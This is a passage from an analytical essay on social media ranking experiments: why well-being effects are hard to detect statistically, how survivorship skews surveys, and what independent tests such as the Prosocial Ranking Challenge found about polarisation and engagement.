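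Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts well-being, polarisation and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook staff found that measures of how people felt about the company were "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions.

These results are good evidence that the changes tested didn't greatly alter the average user's well-being within a few months. They can't rule out serious harm to a small group. A rough formula for the number of people a survey needs is

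people in each group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs 6,400 people in each group. If a ranking change lowers the well-being of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, and each group would need 640,000 people. Facebook's survey of 100,000 would probably not detect this effect.

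A platform that knew which users were at risk could survey them separately, which would require far fewer answers. It could also ask about something more specific. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". Participants gave the example of reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, which is much easier than raising general well-being.

Like other tests on viewers, these experiments also miss any effect of ranking on what creators make. Iyer told Hendrix that when he was at Meta, many publishers said the incentives were leading them to publish things they weren't proud of. The experiments therefore leave some of the most worrying possibilities untested, though none of this shows that ranking did harm well-being.

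### Whether coming back means that a feed is good

Because well-being is so hard to measure, platforms tend to rely on retention. Jonathan Stray, who also co-wrote the workshop paper, reasonably argued to Hendrix that someone who comes back to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Facebook's two-year result supports this up to a point. People without the clickbait filter clicked more at first but used the platform less later, which suggests that their extra clicks did not show what they wanted.

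But people also come back from habit. Someone who opens an app at every bus stop counts as retained whether or not they enjoy it. Researchers can test for enjoyment by making people stop for a while, as Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) did in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* when they randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook. People in experiments of this kind were no less happy without social media, which is hard to explain if every return visit leaves them better off.

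Leaving can even be good for a user. Without a filter, Ben might get so fed up with clickbait that he deletes the app and takes up running. With the filter, he might be just content enough to stay and keep wasting his evenings. The filter would then improve the feed and the platform's retention but leave Ben worse off.

Surveys can't easily correct for this, because platforms mostly survey the people who stayed. For example, two groups of 1,000 users might each start with 600 satisfied people. If 100 dissatisfied people leave the group without a filter and 50 leave the group with one, a later survey will find that 67% of the remaining users are satisfied without the filter and 63% with it. The filter appears to have made the feed worse, even though it kept more people. To avoid this mistake, the platform would have to survey everyone it originally assigned to each group, including the people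 who left.

Total activity is also a weak measure because a few people can dominate it. Horwitz describes an internal finding that half of Facebook's friend requests came from people sending more than 100 a day. If the two-year result measured total activity, a change among very heavy users could account for much of that result. The number of people who still visited after two years would be more informative.

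A filter's effect on retention also depends on what it demotes. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting low-quality content usually helps retention, but demoting sensitive content often hurts it. A platform that judged filters only by retention would therefore demote misleading headlines and leave much abuse alone. In practice, platforms moderate more than retention alone would justify. Cunningham says they often spend about 5% of their total costs on moderation, although its effect on retention is typically closer to 0.1% or less.

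He also discusses an outside experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which filtering the most toxic 7% of Facebook content reduced the amount people consumed by 20%. He thought the drop looked oddly large and wasn't convinced that the researchers had ruled out differences in who dropped out. Even a much smaller drop would suggest that good filters don't always make up for the engagement they remove.

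### Experiments run from outside

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent independent test. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the alternatives were close to ordinary quality filters. One moved up posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity. The remaining three replaced political posts or added news.

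Across all five, dislike of the other party relative to one's own fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The version that both promoted and demoted posts reduced the measure by 0.042. The version that only promoted posts had no statistically significant effect, but the two results were too close to show that demotion made the difference.

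Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The decline came mainly from two versions, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that unwelcome news may be unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced ones people valued. Adding news was also one of the best ways to reduce partisan dislike. The same posts therefore seem to have improved one outcome and worsened another, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove that conflict.

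The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", is a little generous. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives were a respite. That would fit what X's former head of product said about angry replies, but the experiment didn't test it.

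Stray and colleagues summarise two other recent experiments on X. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to demote polarising posts for ten days, and partisan dislike fell by 2.1 points. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched people between X's ranked and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but none on partisan dislike. Demoting polarising posts therefore seems to reduce partisan dislike in a way that switching to a chronological feed doesn't, though the studies also differed in length and participants.

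*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), an entry on a public registry, lists the experiment's dates and primary outcomes, so readers can check whether the researchers later changed what they were measuring. The team also plans to release its data with identifying details removed, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

The participants were not typical users, though. They had agreed to install an extension that recorded their feeds, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Creators also had no reason to adapt.

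Researchers can also look for the effects of filters in public engagement figures. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* (2022) found that engagement per post fell significantly for websites and groups after they had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. This is decent evidence that Facebook's demotions took effect, but a fall in likes and comments doesn't show that readers were better off. Engagement can also fall for other reasons, so *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) checked whether news organisations had posted less and whether people had changed their behaviour on Facebook generally before concluding that the algorithm had caused the decline in reactions.

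Experiments are also getting harder to run. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to their data. Researchers can use browser extensions without the platforms' permission, but this costs more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated that testing one ranking method for four months would cost about $50,000.

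Repeating Facebook's clickbait test would take far more than that. If the standard deviation of users' activity equals its average, a 0.4% change is 0.004 standard deviations, so the formula above gives a million people per group. Data on each person's earlier activity would reduce that number, but an outside team would still have to keep a very large group using its extension for two years, so for now only the platforms can run the test.
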